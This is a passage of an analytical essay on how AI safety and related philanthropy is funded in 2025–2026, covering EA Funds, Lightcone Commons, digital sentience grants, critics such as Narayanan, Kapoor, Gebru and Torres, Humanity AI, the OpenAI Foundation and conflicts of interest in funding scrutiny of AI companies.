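These objections are convincing for global health, which has established programmes that can expand, but less so for AI safety, where Coefficient Giving's staff were already overstretched. A malaria charity with more money can buy more nets, but only a few organisations study how to verify an AI treaty, so the field has to create new ones. The shortage of organisations is probably worst in the newest parts of the AGI preparedness agenda.

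EA Funds argued that the Transformative AI Fund was needed because the field has many fellowships and courses that train people but far fewer ways to start the organisations that might employ them. Someone who wants to found one often has to give up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, yet many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds expected most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

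It cited Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months would matter most, and pointed to Coefficient Giving's increased support for GiveWell's recommendations as an example of spending early to prepare for later donors. The reasoning is similar, but Coefficient Giving added $825 million for GiveWell, while the new AI fund started with about $1 million and was still looking for donors.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

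Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Habryka's organisation Lightcone, tries to make better use of existing funders. It builds on the S-Process, a method donors have used to distribute over $100 million. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, each adviser states how valuable extra money would be to each project. An algorithm then goes through the advisers in turn, allocating money from each one's budget to the project where that adviser values extra money most.

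On Lightcone Commons, each funder lists projects in the order they would fund them and says how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Funders who don't know the projects can rank evaluators instead and use the evaluators' lists to guide their giving.

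Suppose Ana is giving away $3 million and Ben $1 million. Ana would give a project up to $100,000, and Ben would give it up to $200,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so Ana pays $75,000 and Ben $25,000. Ben pays the second $100,000 alone. The project gets $200,000, and neither of them has to guess what the other will do.

Ana could save $75,000 by pretending not to care about the project, because Ben would then pay for all of it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, one of the platform's evaluators, conceded that people can game the system somewhat but thought that others would notice. This seems reasonable for a small group of funders who meet every three months and want to keep one another's trust, but it may work less well if dozens of strangers join.

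The organisers expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round, with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others. Individuals, companies and charities in most countries can apply, and the organisers imported almost all the Long-Term Future Fund's live applications whose authors had agreed. The old fund's applicants could therefore seek money through the new platform, but it did not replace the fund for small donors, since it looks for funders who might give at least $50,000 in a round.

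Most of the old fund's remaining $2.8 million was to go through this first round. This created a conflict of interest because Habryka was a manager of the fund and also ran the platform that would receive the money. The platform normally charges a 3% fee and pays evaluators another 2%. Lightcone waived both charges, which would have totaled at most $140,000, for this contribution.

A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the more important conflict of interest was in who gets the grants, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognises it.

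The commenter is right that the fee was the smaller problem, because the choice of recipients affects 20 times as much money. Having several funders in a round helps a little, since they can read and challenge one another's reasons, but none can block another's grant. Excluding every evaluator who knows an applicant would probably exclude most people who understand the work. Publishing those connections alongside the grants would be more practical and let donors judge for themselves.

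### If the money never comes

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, but by 24 November they had fallen below the listing price, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Each dollar off the share price cuts the promised donations by about $1.6 billion, not counting the founders' pledges. OpenAI's listing was still only a possibility for 2027, Reuters reported in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

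The movement had already lost one expected fortune when FTX collapsed. The new wealth comes from more people and from companies with large revenues, so it is unlikely to vanish within days. But it still depends mostly on two companies in one industry.

The Next Web warned that if organisations that scrutinise AI companies rely mainly on donations from shares in those companies, a fall in share prices will cut their budgets, perhaps just when their work is most needed. Shares can fall because of interest rates or doubts about profits, neither of which makes a dangerous model any safer. The loss of funding would be less worrying if shares fell only because AI had turned out to be less powerful than expected.

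The donors may also prefer other causes. Anthropic itself promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and at least one of its founders planned to give to a government savings programme for American children. Pollard found that charities were preparing cautiously. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, had arranged a larger supply of mobile phones for recipients, but its chief executive said he couldn't foresee what would happen.

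Small early grants are a fairly cheap way to prepare for new donors, because a failed $25,000 pilot loses little even if those donors never arrive. EA Funds also argued that new projects will always need to start small, whatever happens to total funding. People who leave secure jobs to found organisations take the greater risk. If their pilots succeed before the new donors appear, they will soon need more money than the Transformative AI Fund usually gives, and many will have to turn to Coefficient Giving.

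## Digital sentience as a test of whether money followed the wider agenda

Digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally, appears on nearly every version of the wider agenda. MacAskill included AI welfare in his list of new causes, 80,000 Hours has treated digital minds as an emerging priority, and the Transformative AI Fund accepts applications on the subject. Digital sentience is a good test of whether funding followed the agenda, because few funders support work on it and the effective altruism movement's largest donor ruled out funding it for more than a year.

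The problem is separate from alignment because an AI system could do exactly what its makers want and still suffer while doing it. Alignment might even be part of the harm. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's work in the field by Caviola, Saad and Millership (2026), includes a paper by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, who argue that the creators of AGI risk a catastrophe if they don't align it and commit a serious moral wrong if they do.

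### What Good Ventures ruled out

On 14 June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one area. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. It said it had expanded quickly and that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", because each one took its leaders' time and energy. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

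The announcement didn't name the subjects, but Berger (2024), in *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures*, gave digital minds as an example of a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund. So Good Ventures' decision blocked a new programme rather than ending an existing one.

The clearest losses were in animal welfare. A few months later, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone from the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to keep the insect research going through 2026. The writer thought Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called this speculative.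 This is compatible with Berger's account if the organisation lost grants it had hoped for, or if Open Philanthropy had made occasional grants without a digital sentience programme.

Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments under Berger's post. He had enough money, he said, but every subject also took attention and energy and could bring stress or political trouble, which he found harder to accept where he lacked conviction. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money more than the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs did.

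Moskovitz first suggested that work on digital minds encourages people to think AI safety is about machines that become conscious and turn on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He took the remark back, saying readers had misunderstood what he meant to agree with. He added that he did consider digital minds worthy of moral concern and that the work did not yet need much money. He hoped another funder would pay for it and help explain it to the public, and said he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

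Oliver Habryka of Lightcone disagreed with almost all of this. Habryka would have been very surprised if research on digital minds had damaged anyone's reputation, and thought a movement that never asks whether the minds it wants to control have moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path". Habryka also believed that unusual subjects like this one had drawn other rich donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, to AI risk. Moskovitz found that hard to believe, and neither had data on it.

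On 1 October 2025, Berger added a comment saying Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not yet decided where the grants would fit or whether to invite applications. He didn't think this was a huge change, because other donors could already pay for promising projects.

### A vote on 5%

Just over two weeks after the original announcement, the EA Forum held a debate week on the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority". In *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, Toby Tremlett defined a priority as something that should receive 5% of the money and 5% of the people that effective altruists are free to direct to any cause.

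Nobody was sure how much money or how many people the proposed 5% meant. One commenter put the money at roughly $10 million by the end of 2025 and thought it might be very hard to spend. In the discussion of *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications* (2024), written by the proposal's main critic, a user called JWS, people spoke of around $50 million a year. To estimate the number of people, JWS took 5% of the 8,983 who had made Giving What We Can's lifetime pledge, or about 449. Another commenter pointed out that most people who pledge money don't work in the field, and arrived at 67 to 114.

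More than 558 people voted, and 53 of them moved by at least a quarter of the scale during the week (Tremlett, 2024, *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*). Tremlett thought the votes were "quite nicely distributed" but gave no average. An average would have meant little because voters could interpret the scale differently. One user asked how to vote if they favoured 3%, and would have marked strong disagreement, while Tremlett suggested treating partial agreement as a figure under 5%.

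A commenter on JWS's post more usefully suggested starting with $5–10 million and about 45 people, and growing only as good options appeared. JWS was happy to fund a couple of established researchers, so the two were closer than they looked on the voting scale. Most of the disagreement was about how fast a tiny field should grow.

### Longview tries to create a field

In mid-2025, Longview Philanthropy formed the Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Caviola and colleagues describe the consortium's invitation to applicants as the first large-scale funding call specifically for digital sentience.

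Zach Freitas-Groff, who ran it, is an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science. Freitas-Groff (2025), in *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*, saw no particular reason to be one of the field's few grantmakers, but took it on because only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. Longview offered fellowships for researchers, support for people changing careers, and grants for practical projects. It repeated the offer in 2026 with some changes:

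| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 9 July | 24 July |
| Funders named | Longview, The Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures | Longview |
| Research fellowships, per year | $55,000–125,000 | $55,000–150,000 |
| Typical project grant | no range given | $50,000–2 million |
| Name for the subject | digital sentience | digital minds |

The Navigation Fund had handed its work on digital sentience to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Freitas-Groff (2026) wanted more research on what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, a question philosophers have discussed much less than consciousness. Freitas-Groff had also become more interested in how society should respond, and in what trade between AI agents means for any interests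 the agents may have.

The amount of money that reached recipients is harder to establish. After the 2025 round, Longview opened a Digital Sentience Fund and told donors that it had vetted about $2.5 million worth of projects that could start immediately but had no funding. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* preserves a copy of the appeal, which lists two training programmes (MATS and Future Impact Group), the nonprofit Eleos AI, and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy as strong opportunities. The appeal shows where Longview wanted money to go, but not how much each organisation received. Outsiders can't add up the grants because this is one of Longview's private funds.

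Its manager roughly estimates that about half of the money has gone to building the field, 40% to research and a little over 10% to work aimed at AI companies. Some longtermists would prefer a narrower focus because they expect broad training to attract people who want to know whether today's models are conscious. They think far more may depend on which kinds of minds people later create in enormous numbers. But work on that second question also requires lawyers, engineers and policy experts who know the subject, and hardly any exist.

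Eleos AI, which studies AI sentience and wellbeing, gives an idea of the scale. In 2025 it carried out an outside welfare assessment of a model for Anthropic. Impala Digital's *Eleos AI Research Inc* lists its 2024 revenue as $762,200 and its annual budget as $300,000. That budget would pay two of Longview's best-paid research fellows for a year. No single funder provided half of its income, which is unusual in this field and would have protected it from a decision like the one Good Ventures made. Eleos has probably grown since, as it advertises on MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* for people to help run events, such as a workshop to introduce legal experts to AI welfare.

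Other sums are hard to compare. Rethink Priorities says in *2025 results* that its Worldview Investigations team could use another $2 million, but that team also compares causes and studies how AI systems handle risk. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade, or about $60 million a year, on studying how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. That is far more than any known sum for digital minds. The work could eventually help researchers judge which machines are conscious, but it is neuroscience and would make sense even if nobody worried about AI.

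### Spending money on a question nobody can answer

Longview concedes in its 2026 call that there is no reliable method for telling whether an AI system is sentient. A chatbot's complaints of pain prove very little, because it learned to write from people who feel pain. Researchers can do somewhat better by changing something inside a model and checking whether its description of itself changes to match. A match would show that the model can report on its own workings, but it could presumably do so without feeling anything.

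JWS argued that the chance of making progress might be low enough to cancel out even astronomical stakes. The stakes are also uncertain. Shiller (2025) suggests in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, but the figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Such a loose estimate is a reason to look into the subject, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to spend $2 million or $50 million.

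Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of AI consciousness and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, answered that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Both could be right, since Suleyman was describing current models and Long future ones. Long's claim matters more to funders because training a researcher takes years.

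Mark MacCarthy argued in an article for the Brookings Institution that other problems deserve scarce resources more than digital sentience does. This would be a serious objection to spending 5% of a movement's money on it, and JWS thought spending that much would probably take some resources from work on animals, whose suffering is far less speculative. The objection has little force against the sums Longview has been raising. Some of the research also concerns harm to people. Users have developed delusions that their chatbot is conscious or divine, and better evidence about what these systems are might help prevent these delusions, or at least help people talk users out of them.

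The objection that seems strongest to people who work on AI safety is that sympathy for AI could be dangerous. If the public comes to believe that models suffer, it may resist shutting them down or restricting them. A reading group that took up the subject after the debate week ran into this problem almost immediately. In a comment on Tremlett's retrospective, its organiser described inventing an AI that might be developing sentience, and said basically everyone in the group responded that they had to destroy the computer. The group then tried to think of a way for an AI to show that it deserved moral concern without also showing that it was dangerous, but could not think of one.

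Longview lists both "overzealous sympathy" that blocks safety measures and denial of real evidence as ways public debate could go wrong. It prefers open-minded research to advocacy and looks for applicants who understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk. That should help, although Longview can't control what people hear from journalists, companies or the models themselves.

### Norms before evidence

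A funder could accept all this and still wait. During the debate week, Zach Stein-Perlman argued for concentrating on AI safety now and leaving AI welfare until people have aligned superintelligent advisers and time to think. The same argument is made for leaving other problems to aligned AI, but AI welfare is the one problem where the AI adviser has an interest in the answer.

One commenter on JWS's post doubted that the question would stay open for so long, because within a few decades AI systems might be so involved in people's work and relationships that changing how society treats them would be extremely hard. The commenter also expected AGI to be good at working out what follows from people's moral assumptions but not particularly good at choosing those assumptions.

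The same commenter compared the situation to factory farming, where campaigners in the 1880s or 1930s might have won bans on some terrible practices before farmers adopted them. Later campaigners have had to fight an established industry. Another commenter thought the chances were better with AI because people are designing the minds. Anthropic already lets some models end distressing conversations, and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act mentions risks to non-human welfare among those that companies should consider.

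The comparison is persuasive about timing but less so about what to do. Everyone in 1930 knew that hens could suffer, and a campaigner could have said which cages to ban, but nobody can yet say which practices would be the equivalent for a language model. If early norms tend to last, so will mistaken ones, including legal rights for systems that turn out to feel nothing. The argument therefore supports research and cheap, reversible measures, such as letting a model leave an abusive conversation, much more strongly than it supports permanent measures.

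### When one donor says no

Berger warned in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk". In this case the donor still had plenty of money and, by his own account, nothing against the work, but he lacked the energy to form a view on it and answer for it. A small grant on a strange subject can take as much of a donor's attention as a large grant on a familiar one, so an agenda with a dozen new subjects demands a lot of attention from a single donor even when each subject needs very little money.

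More donors would ease this, but Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged earlier attempts to recruit them. It had declined to pay the development costs of Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help several funders make grants together. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that was so and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. Another commenter warned that with more funders, nobody can hold back projects that might embarrass everyone else, as happened when FTX's money arrived quickly.

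Open Philanthropy's staff were interested in digital minds by June 2024, but the first large call for applications came about a year later, from other funders. Good Ventures was probably not responsible for the whole delay. A field with a few dozen people could not have spent $50 million well, and Longview still considers the shortage of people its main bottleneck. But money was short too. Longview ended its 2025 round with $2.5 million of projects it wanted to support but could not fund. That was about a quarter of one per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026.

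## Critics and funders who start from other premises

The donors and researchers who argued about digital minds mostly agreed that AGI might come soon and change the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transition. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, a month after Forethought's launch.

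### If institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do and what people do with it. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

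Some readers took the word "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They published the essay in November to launch STABL, a nonprofit that will study what slows AI's effects and how institutions should adapt.

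The "quadrant" is one corner of a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who defend existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

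Forethought is hard to place on this chart because it takes both fast technology and slow institutions seriously. It thinks slow institutions make fast technology dangerous, while Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions limit how fast the technology can change society.

Who is right may depend on who is using the AI. Slow institutions hold back useful, regulated applications much more than they hold back attacks. A hospital has to wait for trials before giving patients a new drug, even if AI designed it quickly, while someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers needs nobody's approval. This difference makes the transition more dangerous than the comparison with electricity suggests, but it also strengthens the case for the defences that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

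They don't go through Forethought's list of problems, but their premises suggest roughly this division:

| Problem | If institutions set the pace | What an intelligence explosion would add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens and cyberattacks | Still urgent, because capable models will be widely available | Much less time to build defences |
| Lost jobs and tax revenue | Serious, but spread over decades | A sudden fall in most people's wages |
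| Poor collective decisions | Still a problem | Leaders might have days to make decisions that now take years |
| A coup by a few people with exclusive access to the best AI | Unlikely while rivals have similar models | A lead of a few months could be decisive |
| Digital minds | Depends on what people build | Enormous numbers of them before anyone has agreed on rules |
| Ownership of space resources | Little reason to hurry | The first mover might gain a lasting advantage |

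The risk of power concentration depends only partly on an intelligence explosion. An insider who wants to keep the best system to themselves needs a large lead over everyone else, and Kapoor and colleagues don't expect anyone to have one. But someone who builds a secret loyalty into a military robot only needs an army to buy the robot. Power could also concentrate slowly as governments come to depend on AI companies for their income, a process that could take decades and still end badly.

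The two groups disagree most about drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict limit on who may run powerful models prevents 50 units of harm if an intelligence explosion happens and causes 10 units if it doesn't. The limit is worth having if the chance of an explosion is above one in six. Checking orders for synthetic DNA helps in both cases, so its supporters don't have to agree on the forecast.

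Narayanan and Kapoor described what they considered the median outcome and did not try to estimate probabilities. Someone could accept their forecast, still put the chance of an explosion at one in five, and therefore support the limit in the example. Their argument is a much better case for resilience than against stronger measures.

Kapoor and colleagues are at least trying to test the possibility they doubt. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and tasks where it isn't. But much of AI research is easy to check, since researchers can measure how well a new training algorithm works. Progress on those parts alone might speed up the field considerably. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should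 give them some warning if they are wrong.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. This may explain why people share the essay, but it isn't evidence about how quickly AI will change the world.

Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, but they don't compare what funders spend on each defence. The claim is doubtful if resilience includes biosecurity, to which Coefficient Giving had committed over $150 million in 2026 by September. It is more plausible for the ability of courts, schools and local governments to cope with AI, which hardly any funder of AI safety supports.

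A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the case against drastic intervention does not apply to laws about harms that generative AI causes now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Another group of critics thinks those harms should come first.

### Distant futures and present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI as well as to the forecasts. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Torres once supported longtermism. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they grouped longtermism and effective altruism with transhumanism and related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

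The criticism of longtermism is most convincing as an argument about who gets to decide. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, raising the chance that they do by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives, more than almost any project could save today. But nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, so the result depends on who makes the estimate. Often it has been researchers who depend on a few very rich donors, several of whom made their money in technology. People who label training data for low pay, or lose work to AI, have no comparable influence.

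Gebru and Torres also argue that no set of tests can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose and such a system has none. They would rather people built systems for well-defined tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among the researchers who question the motives and values behind claims about AGI.

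Others had reached parts of this view separately. In 2021, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that ideas from 1990s science fiction still shape the debate about AI.

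An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, which weakens the arguments that trace ideas about AI to science fiction and eugenics. Vernor Vinge, whose essays and novels Farrell and Shalizi discuss, could have been right about AI for bad reasons. The history matters more as a warning about which people a plan for humanity's future might leave out.

Zabel answers the charge of speculation better by arguing that people alive today are in danger if AGI comes soon. The dispute is then about forecasts. This reply works for biosecurity, alignment and coups, but not for the settlement of distant galaxies or the rest of MacAskill's *Better Futures*, where the critics have a stronger case because those topics depend on the value of the far future.

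These critics are also partly right about money, since Open Philanthropy made cuts in 2023. But its health funding surged in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that the movement's largest donor has abandoned the poor.

The wider agenda also brought longtermists closer to critics such as Siddarth and colleagues, who were worried about concentrated power more than three years before Forethought published its paper on coups. By September 2026, some critics were also moving toward longtermists. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to fear AI and regulate it aggressively.

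Gebru and Torres still disagree with advocates of AGI preparedness about the remedy. The advocates mostly ask how experts, companies and governments can handle AGI's arrival, while Gebru and Torres want people to be able to decide against building it. A longtermist could agree that more people should have a say, but anyone who expects AGI within a few years will doubt that a slow public process can finish in time.

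Both sides also have interests. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes rival factions that seldom acknowledge any view but their own, and advises lawmakers to look at what lies behind their arguments, including who pays them.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI and promised it $500 million over five years. The joint programme starts from a position close to the critics'. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the foundation's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim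 as reducing AI developers' control over the technology.

The coalition chose five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Some of this overlaps with AGI preparedness, especially on jobs and democracy, but the coalition's examples are closer to daily life. Under security, it mentions driverless cars and automated credit decisions. It does not mention AI takeover or digital minds in its list of priorities.

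Much less money is known to have gone out than the headline figure suggests. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the coalition's shared fund awarded $8 million to 12 organisations in May 2026. The other $10 million was for an open call that had not yet begun. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists a further $10 million in the foundation's own grants, including $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security and $1 million for research on how AI affects workers and the economy.

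Known awards from these two sources total $18 million, or 3.6% of the pledge. The real total is probably higher. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that members make grants on their own as well as together, and the other nine foundations' grants also count towards the $500 million. Counting members' own grants makes the pledge hard to check. If a foundation that has always supported the arts pays for a project on AI and copyright, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has added money or relabelled part of its existing budget.

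If the members spread their spending evenly over time, it will come to $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed more than three times that to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone.

The open call ran from September to 21 October. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to three of the five subjects, leaving out democracy and security. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, and people affected by AI must lead the projects. For example, teachers could write rules for AI in schools, or workers could challenge their employer's use of AI surveillance. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that are only research or that mainly promote the use of AI tools, so Forethought would probably be ineligible even if it were American.

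The call answers the critics' complaint about who gets to decide, at least within each project, but it doesn't remove rich donors from the process. One of the $500,000 grants went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, so a leading critic of billionaire philanthropy also relies on large private fortunes. The Ford Foundation has a $16 billion endowment, and the Omidyar Network spends the fortune of eBay's founder. Humanity AI's first executive director, Beth Goldberg, joined after eight years at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). This suggests that the critics should object more to how donors use their power than to their wealth, but it doesn't show that the grants are bad.

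### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation has reached some of the same priorities from inside the industry. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba recalls that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, but now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment in almost the same words, and Forethought exists largely because its founders share this view.

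Zaremba also compares AI to electricity, but expects AI to require within years the kind of protection that took decades to develop for electricity. After Edison's power station opened in Manhattan in 1882, people died from fires and electric shocks until society developed insulated wires, circuit breakers, safety codes and independent testing.

The Foundation began with four problems:

- engineered pandemics, where it prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air
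- cyberattacks, especially on organisations that can't afford good security
- the safety of AI models, including independent institutions to evaluate them
- AI's effects on young people, about which there is still little good evidence

The Foundation chose its first four subjects because it considered the risks large and near, and thought it could make a difference immediately. They do not include power concentration or digital minds. The Foundation runs a separate programme on jobs and may add other subjects.

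The Foundation expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences together "in the years ahead", but has given no date and hasn't said how it will divide the money. If half went to resilience, it would cover about 12 years of funding at the level of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to AI safety and related work. When Zaremba wrote, the Foundation was still finalising its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, or about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Zaremba did not name the recipients.

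Medicine has received more so far. The Foundation announced $100 million in life-science grants in April 2026, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million for scientific datasets. They point out that AI has already contributed new results in mathematics, where researchers can check an answer without collecting data. They expect many medical advances to require more real-world data. This closely resembles the argument about bottlenecks, and it comes from a foundation whose wealth depends on AI's success.

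The Foundation's best-documented spending, the People-First AI Fund, has little to do with AI risk. It gives unrestricted grants to American community organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025, out of nearly 3,000 applicants, and later another $9.5 million. According to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), a further $50 million went to 163 organisations in October 2026. Recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, so the fund promotes OpenAI less than it might have.

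OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment by the company to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. The commitment includes subsidised access to its security models, along with training and technical support, so it isn't comparable to $1 billion in grants. This support may make a hospital much safer and may also lead it to become an OpenAI customer.

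### Who should pay for scrutiny of AI companies

Money from AI companies and their staff could compromise the people who are supposed to judge those companies, even if no one asks for a favourable report. An evaluator that hopes to renew a grant may soften its conclusions, researchers may choose questions that the donor likes, and the people most willing to criticise the company may never apply for funding.

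The OpenAI Foundation has an especially direct financial interest in OpenAI. Ransohoff estimated that its share of the company was worth about $220 billion. A safety rule that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would therefore cost the Foundation about $22 billion, nearly as much as it has pledged for resilience and life sciences.

Zaremba's history of electricity mentions Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that fire insurers paid for in its early years. The insurers lost money when bad wiring burned down a building, so they had good reason to want strict tests. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, could lose money when a strict test delays an OpenAI product.

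In its favour, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint OpenAI's directors since the company restructured in 2025, so it could act on a grantee's warning as well as fund the work behind it. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, but he at least understands the technical arguments for caution. It would be stronger evidence of the Foundation's independence if an evaluator it funds publicly advised against releasing an OpenAI model and then had its grant renewed.

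Some grant conditions help protect researchers' independence. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative results. These conditions protect a study once it has begun, but not the choice of what to study or the researchers' chances of getting another grant.

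OpenAI also funds debate about its own policy proposals. Semafor reported that 14 projects would share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company wants others to challenge its ideas as well as build on them. OpenAI probably does want some criticism, but it chose the critics, and groups that rely on its free credits have an extra reason to stay on good terms with it.

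Refusing all such money would rule out much of the expected new funding for philanthropy, which comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also spare the companies an expense, though people who create a risk should arguably pay to reduce it. A compulsory levy distributed by an independent body would make the companies pay without letting them choose their own inspectors. Employees who sell their shares before donating have less of a financial interest in the company's success, although they may still have friends there.

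The risk of a conflict of interest also depends on the work being funded. A donor's Anthropic shares are unlikely to affect a grant for mosquito nets. Donors whose wealth comes from AI could therefore fund health and pandemic defences, while foundations such as Ford and MacArthur support the groups that investigate AI companies. Even those foundations are not completely independent, because a large endowment invested in the American stock market probably includes a lot of technology shares. But they would lose far less than the OpenAI Foundation if a single company had to delay a model.
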